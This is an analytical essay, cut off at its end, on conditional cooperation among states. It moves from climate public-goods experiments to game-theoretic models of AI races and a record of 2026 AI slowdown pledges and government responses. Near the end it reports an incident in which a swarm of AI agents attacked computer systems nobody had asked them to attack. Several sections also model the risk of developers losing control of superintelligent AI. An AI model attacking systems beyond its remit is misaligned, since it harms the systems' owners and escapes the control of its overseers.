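*Interests, Norms, and Support for the Provision of Global Public Goods* (Bechtel, Genovese and Scheve, 2017) tested whether people who match in games also have different political opinions. It put a small public goods game with real prizes into national surveys in four countries. Each person stated how much of a gift card she would share for each amount that another winner might share with her. People who matched more than the median were about 10 points more likely to support costly international cooperation on emissions. But when asked how much of their own income they would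 spend on cutting emissions, with no mention of other countries, these stronger matchers offered less than the others. The tendency to match does seem to carry over to political opinions, though material interests matter nearly as much, since working in a polluting industry lowered support by 7 points.

Bad news from abroad has a limited effect on which climate agreement people choose. In *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement*, Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer (2019) gave about 6,000 people in China and the United States different information about coal use at home and abroad, then had them choose between climate agreements. News that Britain was burning more coal lowered the chance of choosing the most popular agreement by 12 percentage points, but the chance stayed above 75%. The researchers conclude that such failures don't undermine public support.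 But a 12-point drop isn't trivial, and a choice between two agreements is better evidence of which one people prefer than of whether they want one at all.

#### Threats and offers

Voters who refuse to retaliate in kind make some threats hard to believe. If Greece knows that Roman voters will insist on giving 6 whatever happens, its best reply is still to give 3. But voters are more willing to accept other penalties. Tingley and Tomz asked Americans about a country that had promised to cut its use of fossil fuels and then increased it. Only 3% wanted the United States to burn more in return, while 37% wanted to cut off trade, or 51% when the promise was a treaty. Public opinion would therefore support something like Nordhaus's tariffs more readily than a threat to resume polluting.

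Conditional offers don't seem to win over foreign voters either. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023), in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, asked over 10,000 people in ten countries how far their own country should promise to cut emissions by 2030, and later told each of them about a foreign pledge. People raised their figure slightly after hearing of an unconditional pledge 10 points above it, but not after hearing of one that matched it and added another 10 points if others agreed to the same. Conditions helped more at home, where making the last 10 points of a very ambitious national pledge conditional raised support by about 5 points.

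It's unclear how much voters' views affect policy. If four fifths of voters wanted the greatest possible effort regardless of what other countries did, most governments were ignoring them. Tingley and Tomz suggest that interest groups may block action, or that leaders may delay, hoping to win concessions from other countries.

### What voters want on AI

Americans are more willing to match what other countries do when the subject is weapons. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup poll of 3,128 adults in which 39% supported developing AI-enabled weapons, rising to 53% if another country was developing them. This may be self-defence more than reciprocity, because a rival's weapons threaten Americans more directly than its coal does.

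On AI in general, American voters seem to want both restraint and American leadership. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in March 2025 a majority of 2,299 registered voters preferred stricter rules at home even if American companies became less competitive. A majority also wanted to maintain America's lead and slow China's development. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) also finds majority support for American leadership. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports a poll in which guardrails had more support than beating China, though a campaign by artists' organisations commissioned the poll.

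Voters could have both if China held back too, but these results don't show how many would support restraint on that condition. Distrust would probably reduce the number. In an older poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, 74% of Americans did not trust China's ruling party to keep an agreement limiting AI. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, to 33%, after people considered the threat of Chinese leadership. Voters may also struggle to tell whether a rival is holding back. In June 2026, a third of American adults weren't sure whether the United States or China was ahead, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race*.

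### Officials and teams

In 2014 Brad LeVeck and colleagues published an experiment in which 102 policy and business leaders, with an average of 21 years' experience in diplomacy or policy strategy, played the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. In theory, a selfish player accepts any positive amount, but the leaders rejected low offers more often than students did. This is evidence that officials will give up money to avoid an unfair deal, but the experiment didn't test whether they contribute because others do.

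Officials also act on behalf of somebody else. In a 2010 study, Astrid Dannenberg, Bodo Sturm and Carsten Vogt measured attitudes to inequality among people involved in climate policy, and concluded that national interests explained regional differences over climate change better than different views of fairness did. The students who represented Saudi Arabia in the mock climate conferences bargained for a lower carbon price, though they presumably had no personal stake in oil. And when David Victor and colleagues asked climate experts whose pledges were credible, the experts named countries with good political institutions, according to Inside Climate News' *Is the Paris Agreement Working?*. The experts were judging a country's ability to deliver more than its goodwill.

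Governments also decide in groups. Morone and Temerario (2016), in *Are dyads conditionally cooperative?*, repeated the Zurich token game with 32 pairs of Italian students, each pair deciding together. Conditional cooperators made up 34.4% of the pairs and free riders 18.8%, compared with 50% and 30% of the individuals in Zurich. No pair matched the others exactly. With samples this small, the gap in conditional cooperation could easily be chance, and the study had no Italian students playing alone for comparison.

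Other research gives more reason to expect groups to be selfish. Morone and Temerario cite several games, including the ultimatum game, in which teams played closer to the selfish equilibrium than individuals did. In a 2003 review, Tim Wildschut and colleagues found that groups generally compete more than individuals in games like the prisoner's dilemma. Although a cabinet may behave differently from a pair of students, these studies suggest that results from individuals overstate how much a government will contribute out of goodwill.

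### Do governments return cooperation?

*Three-Way Street* (1990), by the political scientists Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman, analysed decades of friendly and hostile acts between the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and found that these governments tended to respond to each other in kind. A selfish government that expects further dealings would do the same, so the pattern doesn't show why they did it. Reciprocating is also easier between two states than over a public good, where a state that cuts its contribution hurts everyone.

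The evidence on climate is mixed. Aklin and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Sam Rowan, who found that countries made more ambitious pledges under the Paris Agreement when their trading partners adopted more climate policies, but not when those partners made more ambitious pledges. Governments may be reciprocating their partners' actions but not their promises. But a partner's policies can also make clean technology cheaper or threaten exporters with border charges, and either would give a selfish government a reason to follow.

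More than 120 countries have made part of their Paris pledges conditional on money or action from others, but governments don't necessarily act on those conditions. In 2010, the European Union offered to raise its 2020 emissions target from a 20% cut to a 30% cut if others acted too. It never raised the target, but its emissions fell by more than 30% anyway, partly because of the pandemic. When the United States announced in 2017 that it would leave the Paris Agreement, no other country followed. If fear of retaliation had been keeping countries in the agreement, we would expect at least some members to have retaliated.

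### Is free riding the main obstacle?

In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) use evidence like this to argue that researchers have misdiagnosed the climate problem. They write that governments adopt climate policies regardless of what other governments do, and whether or not a treaty deals with free riding. They argue that these policies are better explained by conflict within each country between the industries that would lose from them and those that would gain.

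In *Comment*, Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) replied by disputing Aklin and Mildenberger's reading of the theory of collective action. On that reading, governments would reciprocate each other's policies and would do nothing without a formal agreement. Neither prediction holds for Rome and Greece, which each give 4 without a treaty and give less when the other gives more. In the ten-country example, each country acting alone charges $5 a tonne whatever the others do. An observer would see governments acting without an agreement and ignoring each other, even though the price was only a tenth of the efficient $50.

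So the evidence against reciprocity counts against the idea that governments already use threats or goodwill to overcome free riding, but it is not evidence against free riding itself. Aklin and Mildenberger also say that the two theories are often hard to tell apart, because both can predict the same policies.

Both obstacles can operate at once. Suppose that lobbying by coal companies leads each of the ten governments to count only $2 of the $5 of damage its country suffers from each tonne. Their carbon prices would then be:

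| | Each country acts alone | All agree on one price |
|---|---|---|
| Governments count all the damage to their own country | $5 | $50 |
| Governments count two fifths of it | $2 | $20 |

In this example, free riding lowers the price more than the coal companies' lobbying does. With only two countries, lobbying would have the larger effect, because it would cut the price by three fifths and free riding would cut it by half. The British Academy's *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation* also combines the two explanations, arguing that the influence of fossil fuel producers within countries helps create the collective action problem between them. A treaty can help even if domestic politics is the larger obstacle, but governments that take little of the damage into account will sign a weak one.

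### What still holds if states are selfish?

Much of the theory never relied on goodwill, so doubts about whether governments have any don't affect it. They do affect how much one can infer from the experiments:

| Result | Would it hold among selfish states? |
|---|---|
| Separate contributions fall short, and others cut back when one party gives more | Yes |
| A threat to stop cooperating can keep others cooperating | Yes, if they are patient, notice lapses quickly and believe the threat |
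| Matching rates and conditional offers can raise contributions | Yes, if the promises bind |
| Players start by giving about half their tokens and then give less | No, except to build cooperation that pays later |
| People keep promises that nobody enforces | Only if breaking them costs something later |
| People match less when they must refrain from taking | No, because the payoffs are the same |

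The punishment results apply only partly to states, because many students punished strangers at a loss, which a selfish state wouldn't do. In a lasting group, though, a member who spends a token on a fine comes out ahead if the fine persuades the free rider to give three more tokens, because each returns 0.4 to the punisher. But every member would rather let another pay for the fine.

The lowest-proposal rule in the Munich experiment also depends partly on goodwill, since 82% of players joined although each would have earned more by staying out if the other three went ahead. If all four players were selfish, C and D could still sustain an agreement on their own and invest 160 units, or 53% of the optimal 300. A and B could also sustain one with either C or D and invest 240 units, or 80%, because the agreement would collapse if any of the three left. People achieved 83% in Munich. Selfish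 players would first have to settle who stays out, because the rule doesn't specify it.

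## Is AI restraint a public good of the kind these studies assume?

If AI is dangerous, a state that holds back its development lowers the risk of accidents and misuse that cross borders, and this lower risk is a public good. But a state that keeps going may also gain a military or economic lead over the one that holds back, and that lead is rival because it comes at the other state's expense.

Suppose each state's restraint reduces danger by an amount worth 2 to each of the two states, and costs the restraining state 2 in lost commercial gains. If only one state restrains AI, it also loses 3 in advantage and its rival gains 3. If both restrain AI, each gets 2 + 2 − 2 = 2. If only one does, it gets 2 − 2 − 3 = −3 and its rival gets 2 + 3 = 5. If neither does, each gets 0.

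An ordinary public good could produce the same four payoffs without any rivalry, if a state gave up 8 by restraining itself and each state gained 5 from that restraint. But the remedies would differ. With rivalry, an agreement to share the winner's gains would remove the whole reason to race, because a state would then get back exactly what it gave up through restraint. With an ordinary public good, there are no winner's gains to share.

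### How racers trade safety for speed

An early formal model of an AI race, in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), has both a shared part, the risk of disaster, and a rival part, measured by the teams' enmity towards each other. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards rivals.

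Suppose none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by 1/μ times that amount, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. In return, it risks a disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The two balance when s = μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1. The paper's formulas give these risks of disaster:

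| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 (skill matters more) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = ½, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak cuts corners on safety to compensate. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, so the danger is greatest when the race is close.

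*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that secrecy can be harmful. In its model, two firms can change speed at any time, and both lose everything if the more advanced one gets too far ahead of safety research. Hiding new capabilities until deployment makes a slow pace harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In Armstrong's model, teams choose once and never respond to each other, so they learn from information only how much safety they must give up to win. The later model seems closer to the situation of states that can react to each other over several years.

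Making safety cheaper doesn't always help either. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), model developers who divide their spending between performance and safety. Cheaper computing power makes them safer if more computing improves safety faster than performance, and less safe if it improves performance faster. Under many assumptions, it is better to subsidise the developer who cares less about safety, because the more careful developer gives up less safety to keep up with a subsidised rival than the less careful one would.

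*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much of the incentive to race comes from labs ignoring the danger to others and how much comes from competition for a commercial prize. It considers three labs, where a catastrophe at any one ruins all three and finishing early improves a lab's chance of the prize. Labs bound by a common rule would accept another month of delay if it removed 0.25 points of accumulated hazard. A lab deciding alone would require 8.3 points. Of these, 0.25 compensate for the delay itself, 0.5 arise because the lab counts only its own third of the danger, and 7.5 come from the contest for the prize.

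The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57% if one lab alone slows to the pace the common rule would set, and to 6% if all three do. When only one lab slows, the other two also slow a little, whereas Greece cut its contribution when Rome gave more. Gan took the 75% from a scenario and set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at an assumed speed, so the 7.5 points are not a measurement. The contest explains 65% of the extra risk from racing, averaged over both orders of removing the two parts, but 44% if the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%.

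Some race models contain no public good. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who skip safety procedures move faster and save money, but only they bear the risk. The same is true in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a laboratory experiment in which pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. It found that fear of falling behind, the other player's behaviour and people's attitudes to risk contributed to unsafe choices. These results are useful evidence about rivalry, but they can't show whether people would hold back to protect each other.

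### Three pairs of states

The payoffs of two states could take any of these forms:

| | Both restrain | Restrain alone | Race alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation | 2 | −3 | 5 | 0 |
| Trust | 4 | −6 | 2 | 0 |
| Unequal race | 2 | −3 | 5 | 3 for the leader, −3 for the follower |

#### Temptation

In the opening example, a state gains 3 by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 2 if the rival shows restraint, and 0 instead of −3 if the rival races. Trust doesn't help, because a state that is certain of its rival's restraint still gains 3 by racing. But if each state can make a binding commitment to restraint on condition that the other does the same, a state that refuses gets 0 instead of 5, because its rival will race too. Both states therefore accept and get 2.

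If the states met repeatedly and each valued the next round at least 60% as much as the present one, the threat to resume racing could replace the binding promise, as in the token game. But a race may last only a few rounds. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. In the model, AGI may arrive in any round and end the game. The more likely it is to arrive soon, the less the threat of later retaliation matters.

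#### Trust

In the trust case, safety requires both states to restrain themselves. A state that restrains itself alone falls behind and is still in danger, so it gets −6. A state that races alone gets 2, less than the 4 it would get from joint restraint. If a state thinks its rival will restrain itself with probability p, the expected value of restraint is 4p − 6(1 − p) and that of racing is 2p, so restraint is better if p is above 75%. If each state thinks the other is 70% likely to restrain itself, both race, although both would prefer joint restraint.

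Better monitoring could lower that threshold. If a state could detect a race early and restart, so that it lost 2 instead of 6 by restraining alone, it would need to be only 50% sure.

A visible first move can also solve the problem. If one state stops and the other sees it, the second gets 4 by stopping and 2 by continuing, so it stops too. In the temptation case, the second state would continue, getting 5 and leaving the first with −3. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, find something similar for two firms that each prefer to stop only if the other does. The race ends at a definite point if each firm immediately sees the other stop, but both may race until disaster if they find out slowly enough.

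Announcements are weaker evidence than a visible stop, because a state that intends to race also has a reason to promise restraint. It gets 2 instead of 0 if it persuades its rival to hold back.

As with the lowest-proposal rule, adding parties makes the trust case harder. If six others must hold back and each is independently 95% likely to, the chance that all six do is 74%, just short of the 75% that restraint requires. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. Most probably can't compete with the leaders, but their number suggests that two-state models understate the problem. The states must also agree on how much restraint is enough, and in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments cooperation collapsed when players didn't know the threshold.

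#### What separates temptation from trust?

In the single-round version of Abraham and colleagues' model, the answer depends on whether the shared risk outweighs the advantage from cutting corners. Suppose building AGI first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a country that cuts corners has a 75% chance of beating one that doesn't. Cutting corners against a careful rival then raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 75%, which is worth 0.25 × 8 = 2. The countries face the temptation case if the resulting danger lowers each one's expected payoff by less than 2, and the trust case if it lowers it by more.

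However large the danger, both countries racing remains an equilibrium in this model, because one racer creates all of it and a second adds nothing. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, instead let the risk depend on how careful the winner is. They assume a 15% chance that a racing winner loses control of a superintelligent system, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, their formulas give these outcomes at their lower level of technological uncertainty:

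| Cost of losing control, compared with the value of winning safely | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.6 times | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 times | Both race or both pause, depending on trust |
| More than 8.9 times | Both pause without needing any assurance |

If winning brought only 70% of that advantage, the first threshold would fall from 1.6 to 0.8. Agreements to share the benefits of AI could therefore change the problem from one of temptation to one of trust, even if no one became more worried about disaster.

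The type of case may also depend on what states are asked to hold back from. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI models, treats a capabilities race as a case of temptation and adopting safe practices as a case of trust.

#### When one state is ahead

In the unequal race, the leader gets 3 if both race and only 2 if both restrain, so it refuses equal terms even if they are binding. The follower can change the leader's mind by offering it more than 1. The follower would still gain by giving up anything less than 5, since it gets −3 if both race and 2 if both restrain. It could offer trade concessions or accept stricter limits on itself, but either would make the agreement harder to negotiate.

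The leader's refusal also depends on its confidence. If a state gives itself probability q of ending up ahead, racing is worth 3q − 3(1 − q), which exceeds 2 only if q is above five sixths. Two states that are each unsure who leads could accept equal terms that a confident leader would reject. If both are 90% sure of winning, both will refuse, although at least one of them must be overestimating its chances.

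Many models don't include a leader. Abraham and colleagues give both countries the same payoffs, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also assumes a symmetric race between two players. Models that do include a leader can reach the opposite conclusion. Suppose losing control is twice as bad as winning is good, and the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both states are equally careful. Under Roussel and colleagues' formulas, the leader then pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower races.

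The difference comes from how restraint affects the lead. In that model, pausing means taking full precautions, so a leader that pauses can still win. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) also assumes that a joint pause keeps each country's position. Survival is worth 1 to each country and strategic control is worth 4, and the chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both do. After development costs, a country that expects half of the control gets 2.5 from a joint pause and 1.0 from a race. A leader that expects 80% of the control would get about 3.6 from the pause and 1.7 from the race, so it would also prefer the pause. An agreement that preserves the leader's advantage is therefore much easier for the leader to accept than one that lets the follower catch up, though the follower may object.

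### Is there a shared danger at all?

Everything so far assumes that restraint makes the world safer, which many people reject. If restraint brings no safety, the shared benefit drops out of the opening example, and each state gets −2 when both restrain and 0 when both race. A state that restrains alone gets −5 and its rival gets 3. Racing is then best for each state and for the two together, so there is no free riding to overcome, and a binding treaty to restrain would make both states worse off.

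The investor Marc Andreessen argued in 2023 that slowing AI would cause deaths that the technology could have prevented. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology" that will spread gradually, argued in 2025 that societies should build resilience, and that restricting who can develop AI could increase risk by concentrating power. Others fear that limits would mainly protect established companies. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that a moratorium by one country would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". If China stopped too, it would not gain that advantage, but the other objections would still apply.

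Even for people who worry about catastrophe, delay could increase the danger. In Gan's model of the three labs, a slower pace means more months of exposure to systems that already exist, and delay helps only because safety research advances in the meantime. Without that progress, even a common rule wouldn't slow the labs. The case for restraint as a public good therefore depends on what researchers do with the extra time.

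Others accept that AI is dangerous but expect rivals to cheat or refuse. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that hopes for an international safety treaty seemed "fanciful". *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes this passage to dispute the reasoning behind racing. Aschenbrenner's view implies the temptation case, or the unequal race if one also expects the United States to keep its lead.

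The trust case is a better description for those who think a race leads to a shared disaster. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reason for racing is also a reason against it. If superintelligence would give its owner decisive military power, rivals might go to war to stop a state from building it, and a hurried developer might lose control of it. A state that puts survival first should then prefer joint restraint to racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that advocates of racing may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. If the danger is great enough, a state should hold back even when its rival doesn't, and no matching is needed.

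Nobody has measured these payoffs, and two governments may see them differently. Suppose one believes it faces the trust case and the other the temptation case. Without a binding agreement, the second will race, and so will the first once it understands this. With binding conditional promises, the first gets 4 and the second gets 2, and both would accept them. The promises fail if either government sees no shared danger, or if either believes it is far enough ahead to win and nobody compensates it for stopping.

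## What does this work predict for states matching each other's AI restraint?

No two states have yet agreed to matching limits on AI development. The closest evidence comes from a few American companies that slowed some of their work in 2026, and from how the American and Chinese governments responded. Company conduct is only indirect evidence about states, because companies have a government above them that could hold them all to one rule. Companies also have less to lose if a rival gets ahead, since they would lose customers rather than a war.

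### The record to December 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic, the US company that makes Claude, dropped its commitments to unilaterally pause development. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

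Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as employees, whatever its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common limits. Their governments would try to reach a deal with authoritarian states, to the extent that they could verify compliance.

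Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, had just told his staff that the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading labs, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). Within a day of Amodei's essay, Altman promised to admit evaluators too, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted that "Dario is right".

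Neither government joined in. The president said he wanted to keep America's lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman warned against "fear-mongering". Hsiao (2026) writes in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* that Chinese state media called the proposal an American containment strategy, and that European governments said halting AI was not an option.

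Later that month the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and open a channel for AI incidents. It isn't clear which incidents would qualify (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

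On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Altman wrote the same day that OpenAI had slowed too, "at a real competitive cost". Two days later Gao Wen, who sits on China's strategic advisory committee on AI, told a Hong Kong forum that "development is paramount". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) quotes both Altman and Gao.

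On December 8, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether China would agree to a coordinated slowdown of AI development. Spokeswoman Mao Ning did not say yes or no and pointed to talks at the United Nations, according to 张 (2026), *中方是否同意协同放缓AI发展步伐？*.

### Seven predictions

| Prediction | Confidence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals partly offset one state's restraint | Moderate | Without a deal, rivals slow by as much as the first state did, and more than they would have otherwise |
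| Informal matching erodes if a capable state holds out | Fairly high | The others hold back for years while it catches up |
| States agree on one measure more easily than on tailored terms | Low to moderate | They sign separate limits for each state after talks on a common measure have failed |
| Binding conditions achieve more than declarations | High | States keep an unenforced limit when breaking it would bring a clear advantage |
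| The leading state wants something in return | Fairly high | It accepts a limit that shrinks its lead and gets nothing for it |
| An agreement that needs every member collapses when one leaves | High | The remaining members keep the same limits for years |
| Refraining is harder to sustain than contributing | Low | Joint pauses last as long as joint safety programmes |

#### Acting alone

This work predicts that if one state slows down, its rivals will have less reason to slow down themselves, because they are already a little safer. In the charity experiments, people cut their own gifts by roughly half of what somebody else added. The prediction applies only to rivals that already hold back somewhat because they fear the danger, since a government that sees no danger has no restraint to cut. I am only moderately confident in it because rivals in a race can also respond by slowing down.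 In Gan's model of three labs, the other two slowed slightly when one did.

OpenAI says it slowed as well, which seems to contradict the prediction, but both companies may have been reacting to the same news. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing: AI was speeding up its own development, and in an incident involving OpenAI, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. OpenAI knew about both, so it might have slowed even if Anthropic hadn't.

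Some forecasters want the United States to move first anyway. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project recommends pausing AI research to show China that the United States is serious, then negotiating, and resuming as slowly as possible if China insists on racing. This could work if China would rather stop than race alone. Otherwise, China gains from the pause while the talks last. The pause would at least weaken the United States' bargaining position less than an irreversible one would, because the United States could resume.

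#### When one state holds out

In the token game, one free rider was enough to ruin cooperation among three exact matchers. A holdout in AI has the same effect only if the others think it can catch up. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If each six-week delay set the Americans back by a full six weeks, four to nine delays would use up that lead.

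The actual sacrifice may be much smaller. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, although he thinks the model slightly understates the effect. Anthropic kept doing research during the delay, so much of the progress continued. If the estimate is right, the delay barely reduces Anthropic's lead and gives the world little extra time, so it is weak evidence about whether a company would keep making a large sacrifice while others raced.

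Anthropic's decision in February fits the prediction better. The company had promised to stop regardless of what its rivals did, and it gave up that promise while they carried on. But it didn't abandon restraint altogether. Nine months later it delayed training, although no rival had committed to doing the same.

Companies also compete for recruits, which gives them a reason to follow a good example. States mostly lack this reason, and China's government is unlikely to slow its laboratories to attract American job applicants. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but objects that Anthropic's strategy also encourages others to race towards superintelligence.

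#### One measure or many

A uniform minimum worked better than tailored deals in the Munich experiment, but those players wanted almost the same minimum, and the United States and China probably don't. AI also has no obvious equivalent of a carbon price. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* describes three proposals the industry has discussed and predicts that developers will have trouble agreeing on one.

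States have matched restraint with a single measure before. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain and Japan limited the total tonnage of their battleships in the ratio 5:5:3. Battleships take years to build and are hard to hide, so each country could see roughly what the others were doing. But the treaty didn't limit the total tonnage of cruisers, and the three navies then competed in building those. A limit on one input to AI could likewise shift competition to other inputs.

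#### Promises that bind

Groups with a non-binding minimum contribution cooperated at first, then less once some members fell short of it. So far the American and Chinese understandings on AI are declarations, and neither government has said what it gave up for them. The prospects for a binding agreement look poor. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. China wants a global framework, as Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) shows, but that doesn't mean it has agreed to a limit.

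Each state could instead bind itself by a national law that lapses if the other exceeds the same limit. A government must first be able to stop its own companies from exceeding that limit. Amodei wants Washington to have the power to block the release and training of dangerous models. Garekar (2026) writes in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Congress was divided and inactive on AI regulation in September.

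#### Paying the leader

As in the unequal race, a state that is ahead may refuse equal restraint unless the follower pays it, especially if restraint would let the follower catch up. Bessent said after the November summit that American labs need to keep their lead. In the same week, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

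Washington would therefore find it easiest to accept a slowdown that preserved its lead, which Amodei says coordinated pacing would do. But Beijing has most reason to refuse that kind of slowdown, and its state media already describe a slowdown as containment, so Beijing, as the follower, might need compensation too.

Offering China access to chips would speed up the AI development it is supposed to restrain. China may also value the offer less than expected, since Bessent says it has ordered few of the H200 chips it can already buy under licence. Trade concessions would be safer, because they could compensate either side without making its models stronger. The US and Chinese governments are already discussing tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each other.

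#### When a pivotal state leaves

In Heitzig's four-country example, one withdrawal ended the whole agreement. An AI agreement between the United States and China would be at least as fragile, because each would hold back only while the other did. No such agreement exists, so this prediction is based on arithmetic and on what happened to other treaties. For example, Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, and the treaty's limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

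If the matching collapsed, each state would return to the restraint it would choose alone, which needn't be zero. A government that fears accidents at home might keep some of its rules. The states could agree to relax the limits gradually if one of them left, but then a state would lose less by leaving.

#### Holding back or contributing

Students in Nottingham matched each other less when they had to refrain from taking than when they had to contribute. Purely selfish states wouldn't show this difference, so the result applies to states only as far as goodwill among voters and officials affects policy. This makes the prediction based on it the least certain of the seven.

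The companies' record fits the prediction. Evaluator access is a contribution, and Anthropic specified it in detail, with desks, badges, laptops and a right to publish. OpenAI promised to match it within a day. The promises to slow down were much vaguer. But access is also cheaper to provide and easier to define, which alone might explain the difference. If the prediction is right, two states would do better to begin with joint testing or shared safety research than with a pause.

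### What could states match?

A matching rule needs one number that rivals can see and that is costly to fake. There are four main candidates:

| Measure | What a rival can see | How a state could cheat | Effect of better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation in the largest training run | Little without inspectors | Split a run, or move work to later stages of training | A fixed limit allows ever stronger models |
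| Number of advanced chips | Large data centres and imports | Rent chips abroad, or hide domestic production | Each chip achieves more |
| Length of delays | Release dates, but not internal use | Announce an early date and then "delay" it | The same delay gives up more progress |
| Safety spending | Published budgets | Relabel ordinary research | Little direct effect |

#### Computation and chips

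A fixed limit on training computation becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Suppose that each year the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third of what it was. A limit set at a tenth of the computation a dangerous model needs today would stop preventing that model after about two years. If the requirement fell to a tenth each year, the limit would last one year. States could lower the limit on a schedule, but they would have to agree on the rate as well.

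Chips are easier to see, because thousands of them need a large building and a lot of electricity. But an equal limit would affect the two states very differently. Anthropic writes that democracies hold a substantial lead in computing power, which it calls the most important ingredient in developing leading models. Suppose America has 10 million advanced chips and China has 2 million. A limit of 2 million each would take away four fifths of America's chips and none of China's. If both instead halved their stock, America would keep 5 million and China 1 million, so the ratio would stay at 5 to 1. As with battleships, the negotiators would have to agree on a ratio before they could use chips as the measure.

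A chip count also doesn't show how the chips are used. A state could stay within its limit and quietly move chips from serving customers to developing new models. The AI Futures Project therefore prefers to limit the computing power used for AI research. Such a limit targets the source of the danger more directly, but a rival can't check it from outside the data centre. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026), the groundwork for a pause includes ways to assess how companies divide their computing power. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

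#### Weeks of delay

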